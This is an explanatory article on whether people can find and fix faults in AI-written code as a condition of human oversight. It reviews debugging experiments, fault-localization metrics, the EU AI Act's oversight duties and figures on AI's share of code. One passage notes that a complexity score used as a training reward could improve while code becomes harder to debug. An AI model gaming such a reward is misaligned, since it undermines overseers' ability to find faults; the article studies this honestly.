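# Can people debug the software that AI writes? Fault-finding as a condition of human oversight

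## What debugging involves and why oversight of software may depend on it

Debugging means finding out why a computer program doesn't work as intended and fixing it. For most of the history of computing, programmers debugged code that people had written. Language models, AI systems that produce text in response to requests, now write a growing share of code, including most of the new code at some large technology companies. People remain responsible for what that code does. *Human oversight* of software means that people can notice when a system is wrong, understand why, and correct or stop it. Keeping that ability may depend on being able to debug programs that a model wrote.

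People use the word "bug" for two things. A *fault* is a mistake in the program text. A *failure* is wrong behaviour that someone can observe when the program runs, such as a crash or a wrong total. A fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure if nobody runs the program on an input that triggers it. *Fault localization* means finding the lines that cause a failure. *Repair* means removing the fault without breaking anything else. Both draw on *comprehension*, which is how well a person can say what code does, why it does it, and what a change would do.

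Programmers guard against faults mainly with tests and code review. A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In *code review*, someone other than the writer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared program. On GitHub, a large site for sharing code, such a proposal is called a *pull request*. The writer may now be a *coding agent*, a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself to carry out a request. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how people review and accept pull requests that agents write on their own.

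### One bug, from wrong output to checked fix

The program `find` lists files on Unix-like computers. With the option `-mtime -2`, it should list files that changed less than two days ago. Replacing the minus sign with a plus selects older files, and using 2 with no sign selects files exactly two days old. A user made three files, dated one, two and three days earlier, and searched for everything less than two days old. The program should have printed the folder itself and the one-day-old file, but it printed only the file exactly two days old. The user also reported getting the same result with a plus sign or no sign.

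The user's commands already make a usable test for this failure. Three different requests produced the same answer, so the program must lose the sign somewhere between reading the command and comparing the dates. Finding that place means searching about 17,000 lines of code. The search ends at `get_comp_type`, a function that checks the first character of the option to choose between "less than", "more than" and "exactly". The function also moves a pointer, which marks the current position in the text, forward by one character. The program calls this function twice. On the first call, the pointer is at the minus sign and the result is correct. On the second call, the pointer is already at the digit, so the function finds no sign and returns "exactly".

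A correct repair saves the pointer's position and restores it after the first call, or gives the first call a copy of the pointer to move. A plausible but incomplete repair restores the pointer only when the function has found "less than". This passes the user's test, which uses a minus sign, but leaves `-mtime +2` broken. Checking the repair therefore requires at least one more test, with a plus sign, and a run of the program's older tests to see whether the change broke anything else.

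In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) gave this bug and 26 other real ones, from `find` and the text-search program `grep`, to eleven professional software engineers and one researcher, none of whom had written the code. For each bug, the participants received a short report, the source code and a failing test. They had to name the faulty places, explain the failure and write a patch (a small change meant to fix the bug). By their own records, they spent an average of 32 minutes on diagnosis (localization and explanation) and 16 minutes on the patch. Of the 290 patches they submitted, 97% passed the test that had failed, but two of the study's researchers reviewed the patches and judged only 63% correct.

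The incorrect patches show what a passing test can miss. Sixty of the 108 broke something that had worked before, and 22 only partly fixed the bug. Another 19 treated the symptom, for instance by deleting the line that reported the problem, and 7 changed something that should have been left alone, such as a third-party library.

A bug often involves more than one line of code. A typical diagnosis in the experiment referred to ten statements in three or four separate stretches of code, usually in different functions or files. Even so, for most bugs, more than three quarters of the participants independently named the same main location. Bugs that needed only a small fix could also be hard to diagnose. Of the four bugs that were very difficult to diagnose, three had one-line fixes. One was a `grep` crash in which the program damaged its own memory at one point and crashed at another, far away.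 Google DeepMind (2025) described a similar case from CodeMender, its agent for repairing security flaws. The crash report pointed to an overflow in one area of memory, but the cause was a mistake in how the program kept track of elements in an XML file. The final patch changed only a few lines.

People trace a failure to its fault in several ways. The participants most often followed the failing run forward step by step, or read the code until they understood how it worked. With crashes, many worked backward instead, because a crash gives them a place to start. Some changed the input until the program ran correctly, then compared that run with the failing one. All of this takes skill. In a pilot, five students who rated their own C programming as advanced or expert each fixed about one bug in a working day, while one professional in the main study fixed all 27 in 21.5 hours. *Debuggability*,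 how quickly and reliably someone can localize and repair faults in a program, therefore always depends on the person or tool doing the debugging, and anyone who reports a score for it has to name that person or tool.

*How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*, by Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, reports a companion survey of 180 people, most of them professional developers. It found that debugging took 36% of development time, and that nearly half of that went on diagnosis. To check a fix, 95% said they try to reproduce the bug on the repaired program, but only 57% said they write new tests and 54% said they run the existing ones. This is consistent with the gap between patches that pass and patches that are correct.

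About half of the respondents often or always debug code that is not their own, and two in three are at most moderately familiar with the code they debug. Debugging other people's code is thus much older than coding agents. The *unfamiliarity effect* is the extra difficulty of debugging code that someone else wrote, whether that was a person or a model. A *machine-source effect* would be any further difficulty that arises because the writer was a model rather than a person. A developer who struggles with an agent's program may be experiencing only the unfamiliarity effect, so a study has to compare a model's code with code by another person to tell the two apart.

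### The four-step argument

The argument that oversight needs debugging starts from what a correction consists of. Suppose a program contains a fault that matters. To correct it, a person has to notice the failure, localize the fault, repair it, and check the repair. If any step goes wrong the fault stays in the program, or another takes its place. The chance of a full correction is then a product of four chances, each conditional on the steps before it having gone well:

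P(correction) = P(notice) × P(localize, once noticed) × P(repair, once localized) × P(check, once repaired)

Suppose, hypothetically, that someone notices 90% of failures, localizes the fault in 80% of those cases, repairs 80% of the faults they localize, and checks 90% of the repairs well enough to rely on them. This person is fairly good at every step and corrects about half the faults (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52). If they localized the fault in only 50% of the cases they noticed, perhaps because the code was unfamiliar, and did the other steps equally well, they would correct about 32%.

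Because the total is a product, strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. With localization at 0.5, half the faults would remain even if every other step were perfect. If this person noticed every failure, the total would rise only from 0.32 to 0.36.

In real debugging, people often try again after failing, which the formula leaves out. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a person who notices the fault but fails to fix it gets one fresh attempt at the remaining three steps, with the same chances as before. The totals rise to about 0.74 with good localization and 0.53 with poor, and the gap between them stays about the same. Even these totals are optimistic, because a person makes a second attempt only if they realise that the first one failed, and someone who got lost in a program once may well get lost again.

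The 2017 experiment is a rough real-world counterpart. The researchers gave participants a failing test, so participants did not have to notice the failure themselves. Twelve professionals and 27 bugs make 324 possible corrections, and the professionals produced 182 correct patches, or 56%. They missed the rest despite having a reliable way to reproduce the failure and well-maintained programs to work on.

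The premise most open to doubt is that people must take every step. Users report failures and monitoring tools raise alarms, so the person who repairs a fault is often not the one who noticed it. The argument still holds when a team divides the work, because someone has to carry out each step. Giving localization to a machine changes the argument more, because people then rely on a diagnosis they may be unable to check.

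### Degrees of oversight

A person responsible for a program can oversee it without always repairing it. They can intervene at several levels, which require different amounts of knowledge about the code.

| What the person does | What it takes | Must they localize the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a change | A judgement on whether the change is good enough, from tests, review or trial use | No |
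| Undo a change | Noticing the failure, knowing which change brought it in, and having a sound earlier version | No, but they must trace the failure to a change |
| Explain the failure | Following the wrong behaviour back to the lines that cause it | Yes |
| Repair the fault | An explanation good enough to choose a fix, and a check of that fix | Yes |

Tracing a failure to the change that caused it is much less precise than tracing it to a line, and largely mechanical. The tool `git bisect` takes a version that worked and a version that fails, tests the one midway between them, and repeats this on whichever half contains the break. Searching a thousand changes takes about ten tests, and nobody has to read the code. Respondents to the 2010s survey by Böhme and colleagues rarely used the technique, though it was available to them.

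The main objection to the four-step argument rests on the upper half of the table. If people can reject a bad change, or undo it once it misbehaves, they have stopped the harm without knowing which line was wrong. They can then ask an agent for another attempt and judge that one the same way. On this view, debugging is useful to software companies, but human control does not depend on it. The objection is serious, and how far it applies depends on how often people notice a failure in time, whether a sound earlier version exists to go back to, and whether the next attempt is any better.

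European law already requires some of these abilities in a narrower field. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect and address anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too readily. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Most of these abilities concern rejecting, undoing or stopping what the system does. Detecting and addressing anomalies comes closest to debugging, but the article does not require overseers to find faults in code.

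The article also governs high-risk AI systems, not AI-written software as such. "High-risk" covers AI in uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary payroll program does not fall under Article 14 merely because a coding agent wrote it. The duties also do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) sets out the new dates. The amending law came into force on July 27, 2026.

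### How much code models write, and how often people steer

AI models generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google says its developers then review the code. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who in April 2025 put the share at 20% to 30% in some of the company's projects. It also describes internal Meta documents that set a goal of having agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI was writing more than 80% of merged code (code that has joined the main program) by May 2026, according to a summary on a news aggregator, PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*.

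The figures for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, are much lower but rising fast. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked a million repositories, the shared folders in which projects keep their code. The share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. A share of new code, a share of changes made with some help from an agent and a share of pull requests with an agent as co-author can differ widely for the same project, so ranking companies by these percentages would mean little. Both series that cover more than one date show an increase.

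The companies' own accounts also show that people still work on the code. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, found that parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". Anthropic's figure covers research and development as a whole. Claude "leads" 26% of that work, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

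*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. These are decisions to accept, reject or stop, which people can make without reading the code.

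Google's 88% figure does not measure how deeply people were involved. A developer can steer a change by rewording a request until the tests pass, or by finding the faulty line and rewriting it.

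## How to measure whether a program is easy to debug

Researchers can test directly whether someone can find the faulty line in a program. They often do this by putting *seeded faults*, which are small deliberate mistakes such as a plus sign in place of a minus, into working code and timing people as they look for them. Because the researchers know where every fault is, they can score the answers easily. A 2026 experiment on model-written code used this method.

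### Measuring people

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Share of seeded faults found | Correct lines that the person also marked as faulty, and the time the search took |
| Seconds per fault found | Faults that the person never found |
| False markings (correct lines marked as faulty) | Missed faults, since someone who marks nothing makes no false markings |
| Time to a correct repair | People who never reach one, and how well the others understood the fault |
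| Questions about the code | Whether the person can use that knowledge to find a fault |

The first three measures make sense only together. Suppose a 100-line program contains four seeded faults. Ann marks every line, so she finds all four faults but makes 96 false markings. Ben finds one fault in 20 seconds and stops. Carla finds three in five minutes and makes one false marking. Carla is probably the best debugger, but Ann found more faults, and Ben was faster per fault and made no false markings.

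Timing a repair requires someone to judge whether it is correct. In Böhme and colleagues' 2017 experiment, two researchers took about two days to review the patches. They couldn't just compare each patch with the one the program's developers had written, because 18 of the 27 bugs had at least one other correct fix that worked on a different principle.

Questions are quicker to score. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) showed 63 people, mostly students, up to eight each of 50 Java methods (short named pieces of a program). Participants read each method until they could click either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Those who claimed to understand it then answered three questions, such as the meaning of an abbreviation in the code or the purpose of another method it used.

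Participants claimed to understand the method in about 69% of the 444 trials. In about 20% of all trials, they made that claim but got at least two of the three questions wrong, so roughly three in ten claims of understanding were mistaken. Asking developers whether they understand a program is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. The questions are also a limited measure of debugging ability, since someone can know what an abbreviation means and still miss a reversed comparison.

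Results also depend heavily on who is reading. Reading times in this dataset ranged from 3 to 1,649 seconds. Question scores varied about as much between people reading the same method as between methods read by the same person. If one group debugs program A and another debugs program B, a difference in their times may come from the people. Having each person work on both kinds of code removes much of this problem.

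### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Böhme and colleagues took two years to recruit twelve participants and paid each of them $540. A measure that a computer can calculate would be far cheaper, and researchers have built several from *test coverage*, the record of which lines each test runs.

The idea is that a line is suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests don't. The Ochiai score is one way to put a number on this:

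Ochiai score of a line = failing tests that run the line / √(all failing tests × all tests that run the line)

The Ochiai score goes from 0, when no failing test runs the line, to 1, when every failing test runs it and no passing test does. Abreu (2015) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, each with one entry per test. The first vector has a 1 for each test that runs the line and a 0 for each that doesn't. The second has a 1 for each failing test and a 0 for each passing test.

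Suppose a program calculates the price of an order. Block A adds up the items and runs every time. Block B applies a discount if the customer has a coupon, and block C adds a delivery charge if the order needs shipping. The discount calculation is wrong, so the two tests with a coupon fail.

| Block | Failing test 1 | Failing test 2 | Passing test 1 | Passing test 2 | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
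| A: add up items | runs | runs | runs | runs | 2/√(2 × 4) ≈ 0.71 |
| B: discount | runs | runs | – | – | 2/√(2 × 2) = 1 |
| C: delivery | runs | – | runs | – | 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5 |

Block B scores highest, and it does contain the fault. Suppose someone rewrites the program without the two "if" conditions, so that it always calculates a discount and a delivery charge and multiplies each by zero when it doesn't apply. The program gives the same price as before for every order, and the same two tests fail. But every test now runs every line, so every line scores 0.71 and the scores no longer help locate the fault. If each block had ten lines, a person who started with the highest-scoring lines and chose randomly among ties would reach the fault after an average of 5.5 lines in the first version and 15.5 in the second.

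Ties like this also occur in real programs. Böhme and colleagues calculated Ochiai scores for the file containing the `find` bug from the previous section, in which the program lost track of a plus or minus sign. The line where the trouble starts tied with 25 other statements for the highest score, 0.98.

How easy a program is to debug depends as much on its tests as on its code. *A Test-suite Diagnosability Metric for Spectrum-based Fault Localization Approaches* (Perez, Abreu and van Deursen, 2017) gives the example of a 12-line program that measures height above the ground but subtracts two sensor readings in the wrong order. Four tests together cover every branch (every outcome of every "if"), and one of them fails. No passing test follows the same path as the failing one, so six of the 12 lines remain equally suspicious. A later version of the example adds a passing test that runs only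 the subtraction routine. This test covers no new branch, but it rules out two of the six lines.

### Scoring how well tests can tell lines apart

Perez and colleagues turned this observation into a metric, DDU, which stands for density, diversity and uniqueness. It estimates how well a set of tests would help to locate a fault if one of them failed. To calculate it, make a table with a row for each of *N* tests and a column for each of *M* components, which can be lines, branches or larger pieces of the program. Put a 1 where the test runs the component and a 0 where it doesn't. The metric is the product of three numbers:

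- **Density:** ρ′ = 1 − |1 − 2ρ|, where ρ is the share of ones in the table.
- **Diversity:** G = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)), where each n is the number of tests that share one pattern of coverage.
- **Uniqueness:** U = (number of different columns) / M.

DDU = ρ′ × G × U

Density is best when half the table is ones, because a debugger learns most from a test that is as likely to fail as to pass. Under some simplifying assumptions, this happens when the average test runs half the components. But four copies of a test that runs two of four components also have perfect density, even though the last three copies add nothing. Diversity is low for such duplicates, because it is the chance that two tests picked at random have different coverage. Uniqueness falls when several components always run together, since test results then can't distinguish them.

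In the pricing example, with blocks as the components, 8 of the table's 12 entries are ones, so density is 1 − |1 − 2 × 8/12| ≈ 0.67. All four tests have different coverage and all three columns differ, so diversity and uniqueness are both 1 and DDU is about 0.67. In the rewritten program, every entry is one. Density and diversity drop to 0 and uniqueness to 1/3, so DDU is 0. The result also depends on the choice of component. If the components were single lines, the same program would have a much lower uniqueness, because lines inside one unbroken block always run together.

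An ideal set of tests would run every possible combination of components, but for M components that takes 2^M − 1 tests, which is more than a billion for only 30 components. DDU is meant as a practical approximation. To test whether it helps, Perez and colleagues used a program to generate tests for real bugs in Java software, aiming for either high DDU or high branch coverage (the share of branches that the tests run). They then measured how much of the program someone would have to inspect, going down the ranking from the top, before reaching the fault. The median was 10% with the DDU tests and 31% with the branch-coverage tests. On average, the DDU tests reduced the amount to inspect by 34%, and they did better for 144 of 186 bugs.

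The researchers dropped 171 of the experiment's 357 bugs because the generator produced no usable tests or because none of the tests failed. The result is therefore about locating a fault after a test has exposed it. The DDU tests also covered fewer branches (a median of 75% against 85%), so they might miss some failures that the other tests would catch. *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Program Spectra Diagnosability* (2019), a longer study by the same researchers, also compares DDU with mutation score, the share of seeded faults that a set of tests detects. Tests built for high DDU made localization 17% more accurate.

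These results rest on the assumption, which Perez and colleagues acknowledge, that anyone who looks at the faulty line will see what is wrong with it. The calculation of effort therefore treats the search as over once the person reaches that line.

### Why a good ranking may not help a person

Parnin and Orso tested that assumption on graduate students in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). In the main experiment, 24 students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One was in a version of Tetris, where square blocks moved upwards when the player tried to rotate them. The other was in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files. One group had a ranked list of suspicious lines for the Tetris bug, and the other had one for the NanoXML bug. The lists came from Tarantula, a scoring method in the same family as Ochiai, and clicking an entry opened that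 line in the editor.

The list made little difference overall. Students took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris with the list and 14:14 without it. On NanoXML the times were 20:16 and 22:30. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the list were much faster on Tetris (8:51 against 14:28), a statistically significant difference. This result is weaker because Parnin and Orso picked out the subgroup after noticing that some students benefited more than others. However, an earlier trial had also shown a significant benefit on Tetris.

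They then gave the list to ten new students but changed the ranking for one group of them, moving the faulty Tetris line from 7th place to 35th and the faulty NanoXML line from 83rd to 16th. If rank mattered, this group should have been slower than the other on Tetris and faster on NanoXML. It was slightly slower on both, and neither difference was significant. With ten people, only a very large effect would have shown up, so rank may still matter somewhat.

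The records of students' clicks are more informative. Students rarely went down the list in order. They skipped ahead, turned back, and looked for lines that fitted a guess they already had. Of the ten students in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the list there. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

The Tetris bug shows how someone can look at a fault without recognizing it. The program had the wrong number of possible orientations for the square block, but a reader can't tell that the number is wrong without knowing how the rotation code uses it. The professionals in the 2017 experiment likewise needed about ten statements to explain a typical bug. A ranked list orders those statements without regard to how the program runs, so the reader has to work out how they fit together.

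The list did have some benefits. Students said it gave them places to start. Several students without it changed the rotation code so that the block no longer jumped, which left the wrong number in place, but nobody with the list did that. Tools that explain more may help more. Whyline lets a programmer click on part of the screen and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue, and then shows the statements responsible. Parnin and Orso describe an earlier study in which twenty people looked for two real bugs in a 150,000-line program. Those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger.

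Most developers have never used a ranking tool. In the survey by Böhme and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they would like a tool that points out suspicious statements or functions, but almost none had used an existing one. Another 40% preferred a tool that explains the bug.

A high DDU or a good Ochiai ranking is therefore evidence that a tool can localize faults in a program, but researchers have to measure separately whether a person can.

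### A baseline from professionals

The 2017 experiment by Böhme and colleagues is a useful baseline for human-written code because it used real bugs and nearly all of its participants were professionals. The bugs varied widely around the averages in the previous section (32 minutes for diagnosis, 16 for the patch, 63% of patches correct). Participants rated nine of the 27 as only slightly difficult to diagnose, and the average diagnosis times for these clustered between 15 and 20 minutes, while the hardest bug took about 55. Patching took from 5 to 40 minutes. For the middle half of the bugs, the share of correct patches ranged from 45% to 82%, and for one bug only one participant wrote a correct patch. A comparison of two programs based on one or two bugs from each could therefore easily come out either way by chance.

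On average, ten of the twelve professionals gave essentially the same explanation of a bug. They also had some sense of when they were wrong. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.7 among those who gave the common explanation and 2.4 among those who gave a different one. This is more encouraging than the result of Scalabrino and colleagues, whose participants were mostly students and had to judge their understanding before anyone asked them to explain anything.

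Real bugs also differ from seeded faults, which usually sit in one altered statement and so have a single correct location. The official patch for the `find` bug only added lines. Of the 290 patches that participants submitted, 31% didn't modify any statement in the agreed explanation of the bug. A study that counts only the repaired lines as the location of the fault could therefore mark a good diagnosis as wrong. Seeded faults avoid this problem, but they probably make localization look simpler than it is in practice.

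The baseline probably favours human-written code somewhat. Participants had well-maintained programs and a failing test for every bug, and they got to know both programs as they went along. They were also unusually persistent, since the researchers invited 89 engineers and only 12 finished. But the researchers suggested spending about 45 minutes on each bug, and some participants might have done better with more time. These times therefore can't be compared directly with times from a study of model-written code.

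### Scores calculated from the text of the program

The easiest measures can be computed from the source code without running it or recruiting participants. *Cyclomatic complexity* counts the independent paths through a piece of code, which for simple programs is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Length is the number of lines. Readability scores combine features such as line length, indentation and the number of comments, usually with weights chosen to match people's ratings of sample code.

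These scores can improve even as a program becomes harder to debug. The original pricing program contains two "if" decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. The rewritten version contains none, which lowers its complexity to 1 and makes it simpler by this measure, but test coverage can no longer narrow down the fault. This would be a problem for anyone who used the score as a reward when training a model to write code.

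Code can also be easy to read but hard to understand. Scalabrino and colleagues give a four-line example that fetches a web cookie and attaches it to a request. The names are clear and the lines are short, but a developer who hasn't used the library it relies on can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or cause an error.

Their study compared 121 measures, including complexity, length and readability, with how people did on the 50 methods. No measure had more than a weak correlation with people's own opinion of whether they understood the code, their answers or their reading time. The strongest correlations were about 0.16 in size on Kendall's τ, a scale from −1 to 1 based on comparing pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.16 means the measure puts 58% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. Combining the measures in a statistical model helped a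 little, but the best model for predicting whether someone would answer at least two questions correctly was wrong in a third of cases.

Scalabrino and colleagues chose only methods of about 30 to 70 lines, which is one reason to be careful with this result. Length can't predict much when all the methods have similar lengths, so the study doesn't show how a 10-line method compares with a 500-line one. Still, other research hasn't supported these scores. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (2025) repeated an experiment that had linked features of code to how well people understood it. It used the same code with a different group of students and did not confirm the link.

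Controlled experiments do find that some features of a program affect how easy it is to debug. In *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find faults in 15-line functions. *Identifiers*, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, were whole words (customer), three-letter abbreviations (cus) or single letters, and everything else stayed the same. One function was supposed to collect all the curly brackets in a text, but it added each one to the wrong list. In the single-letter version, the only sign of this was a "c" where there should have been a "d".

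The median time to find a fault was 85 seconds with whole words as identifier names, 99 with abbreviations and 100 with single letters. Developers found about 20% more faults per minute with whole words. *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend* (2019), the journal version, gives 19%. Abbreviations were no better than single letters, so the benefit seems to come from the meaning of the names rather than their length.

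*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 88 Java developers found faults in a program's logic about 14% faster when names were longer and more descriptive. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which break the grammar of the programming language. This makes sense because spotting a missing bracket doesn't require knowing what the code is for.

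People's impressions of code don't necessarily match these results. In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, participants were slightly more likely to say they understood a method when its names were shorter. A readability score based on people's opinions could therefore favour names that slow down the search for faults.

Hofmeister and colleagues could detect a fairly small effect because they compared versions of the same function. Across unrelated methods, differences in subject, library and reader can easily hide such an effect. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, found that comparing code in pairs also makes prediction easier. They trained models on 150 pieces of Java code and about 12,500 human judgements and test results. Models that predicted a score for one piece of code beat simple guessing strategies by at most 33% on average, and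 often did worse than guessing. Models that predicted which of two pieces people would find easier beat the guessing strategies for that task by up to 138% on average, or up to 75% when predicting one particular developer's response.

These percentages are improvements over guessing, so they don't mean that the models were usually right. Nearly all the human data (12,100 items) consists of students' readability ratings for pieces of code about ten lines long, and none of it records anyone finding a fault. The models might be useful for choosing the more readable of two versions of a function. To learn whether people would also find faults faster in that version, researchers would need to run an experiment in which people look for them.

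## Experiments on finding and fixing faults in model-written code

Few researchers have timed people looking for faults in model-written code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) timed 35 students, university staff and professional developers. Each person looked for seeded faults in three short Java programs: one they had written alone, one they had produced with a chat model, and one they had never seen.

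### Own code, prompted code and unseen code

The programming tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, to turn percentages into grades, and to calculate invoices for different types of customer. Each solution was a single method. The researchers rotated the tasks, so for each task some participants had their own code, some had prompted code (code they had produced with the chat model), and the rest had unseen code.

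Participants read a task description before they learned whether they would program alone, use the model or skip the task. They believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to memorize their code. An experimenter tested each solution and returned any that failed, with a hint about one failing test.

The experimenter then put four faults into each participant's own and prompted code, and five into the unseen code so that participants couldn't rely on a fixed number. Typical faults were a number off by one, a reversed condition, or a minus in place of a plus. Participants had to mark the faults with the task description and an example of the method in use, but no debugger, search engine or model.

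| | Own code | Prompted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% (124 of 140) | 80% (112 of 140) | 66.9% (117 of 175) |
| Correct code marked as faulty | 3 of 127 markings | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
| Average time before submitting | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, plain average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per fault found, modelled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

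The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order of tasks and the participant's experience. It uses logarithms, so a few very slow searches affect it less than they affect the plain averages.

People did best with their own code and worst with unseen code on every measure. They took about 2.7 times as long per fault with unseen code (87.2 seconds) as with their own (32.5 seconds). One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this result, describing people as 268% slower with their own code.

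The difference between people's own code and prompted code is smaller and much less certain. The estimated time per fault is 22% lower for their own code, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 1% to 38%. When Oertel and colleagues fitted a second model to only these two kinds of code and added people's ratings of their own understanding, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. They suggest this was because the second model had too few observations and the ratings already captured part of the effect.

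Using the chat model saved participants about ten minutes of programming time, cutting the average from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Looking for faults took only half a minute longer in prompted code than in their own. But they missed 28 faults in prompted code, compared with 16 in their own, or about one extra missed fault for every three programs. In practice, a missed fault could easily take up more than ten minutes.

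### How much of the advantage was memory

After the search, the experimenter went through each marking and asked whether the participant had remembered the original line or found the fault some other way. Participants said they had remembered 59% of the faults they found in their own code (roughly 74) and 34% of those in prompted code (roughly 38). Excluding the remembered faults, they found about 50 in their own code and 74 in prompted code, so the higher score for their own code depended on memory. This doesn't mean that people reasoned better about prompted code, because someone who remembers a line has no need to reason about it.

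Memory helps more with seeded faults than it would with most real ones. The experimenter changed the code after the participant had last seen it, so a person who remembered writing "greater than" could notice that the line now read "less than". When programmers make a mistake of their own, they remember the code with the mistake already in it. Participants also searched for faults in the same session as the programming, when their memory was fresh. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of having written the code.

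Writing code can help in ways that would carry over to real faults. Five participants said the mistakes they made while programming had shown them where to look later. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall as much as comprehension, but they point out that people who rated their understanding one step higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per fault. The measure therefore seems to capture some understanding.

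People were only partly aware of the difference. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both programs, 18 gave both the same rating, 12 said they understood their own code better and 3 said they understood the prompted code better.

### Copying the task, and the checks that people ran

Oertel and colleagues also measured how much of the task description each person copied into their prompts and how much of the final program came from the chat model's replies. People who copied more of the description or kept more of the model's code took longer per fault later on, and those who did both were slower still. A plausible reason is that people have to work out what the program should do when they write a request in their own words, but not when they paste the description.

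The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it covers at most 35 people, who chose for themselves how to use the model. Someone who is tired or in a hurry might both paste the description and search badly. To find out whether pasting slows the search, an experimenter would have to assign some people to paste and others to rephrase.

The screen recordings show no clear sign that participants used any of the ten minutes they saved on writing to check the code more. Of the 35 participants, 25 ran the tests on their own code and 27 ran them on prompted code. The program itself was run by 26 participants with their own code and 25 with prompted code. Somewhat more people reread the task description when they used the model (11 against 7). Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". The setting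 may have encouraged this, since the experimenter tested every solution anyway and failure had few consequences.

### Unfamiliarity or machine authorship

The experiment can't show that people struggle with code because a model wrote it. The unseen condition mixed human-written and model-written code. The unseen solution for the line-break task came from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used library that people wrote, while the researchers had a model generate those for the grade and invoice tasks. Nobody saw both a human-written and a model-written solution to the same task.

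The experiment measures the effect of unfamiliarity. Models wrote much of the code in both the prompted and the unseen condition, yet people found faults about twice as fast in code they had prompted for as in unseen code. They had asked for the prompted code, run it and often corrected it, and this involvement seems to have mattered a great deal.

People can be wrong about whether a human or a model wrote a program. One participant said that human-written code was usually easier to understand, and gave as an example the unseen program, which was also model-written but had been easier to follow than the one they had prompted a model to write.

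The programs were also tiny. Participants spent two to four minutes on each, while the professionals in the 2017 experiment by Böhme and colleagues spent about half an hour diagnosing a typical real bug. Participants only had to mark faults, so the experiment didn't measure how well they could repair them. The sample was small and mixed. Each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault, which probably reflects who took part more than any effect of experience.

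The experiment used a chat model, Qwen3-32B, and no coding agents. The model is fairly small, and the researchers ran it on their own hardware for data protection, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In ten trial runs, it never solved the grade task on the first attempt from the description alone. Participants therefore often had to read and correct its code, and may have learned the code that way. A stronger model that gets the program right immediately would give them less reason to read it. Oertel and colleagues also consider that a stronger model might instead make the code easier to follow by writing it closer to what people expect.

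### Repairing mistakes that a model made itself

An early experiment had people repair a model's own mistakes. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, most of them students, three Java programs with code from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. One program found the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, one was a calculator, and one managed the animals in a zoo. The researchers chose prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, so the experiment can't measure how often Copilot makes them. Participants had 20 minutes per program and could use Copilot for the repairs.

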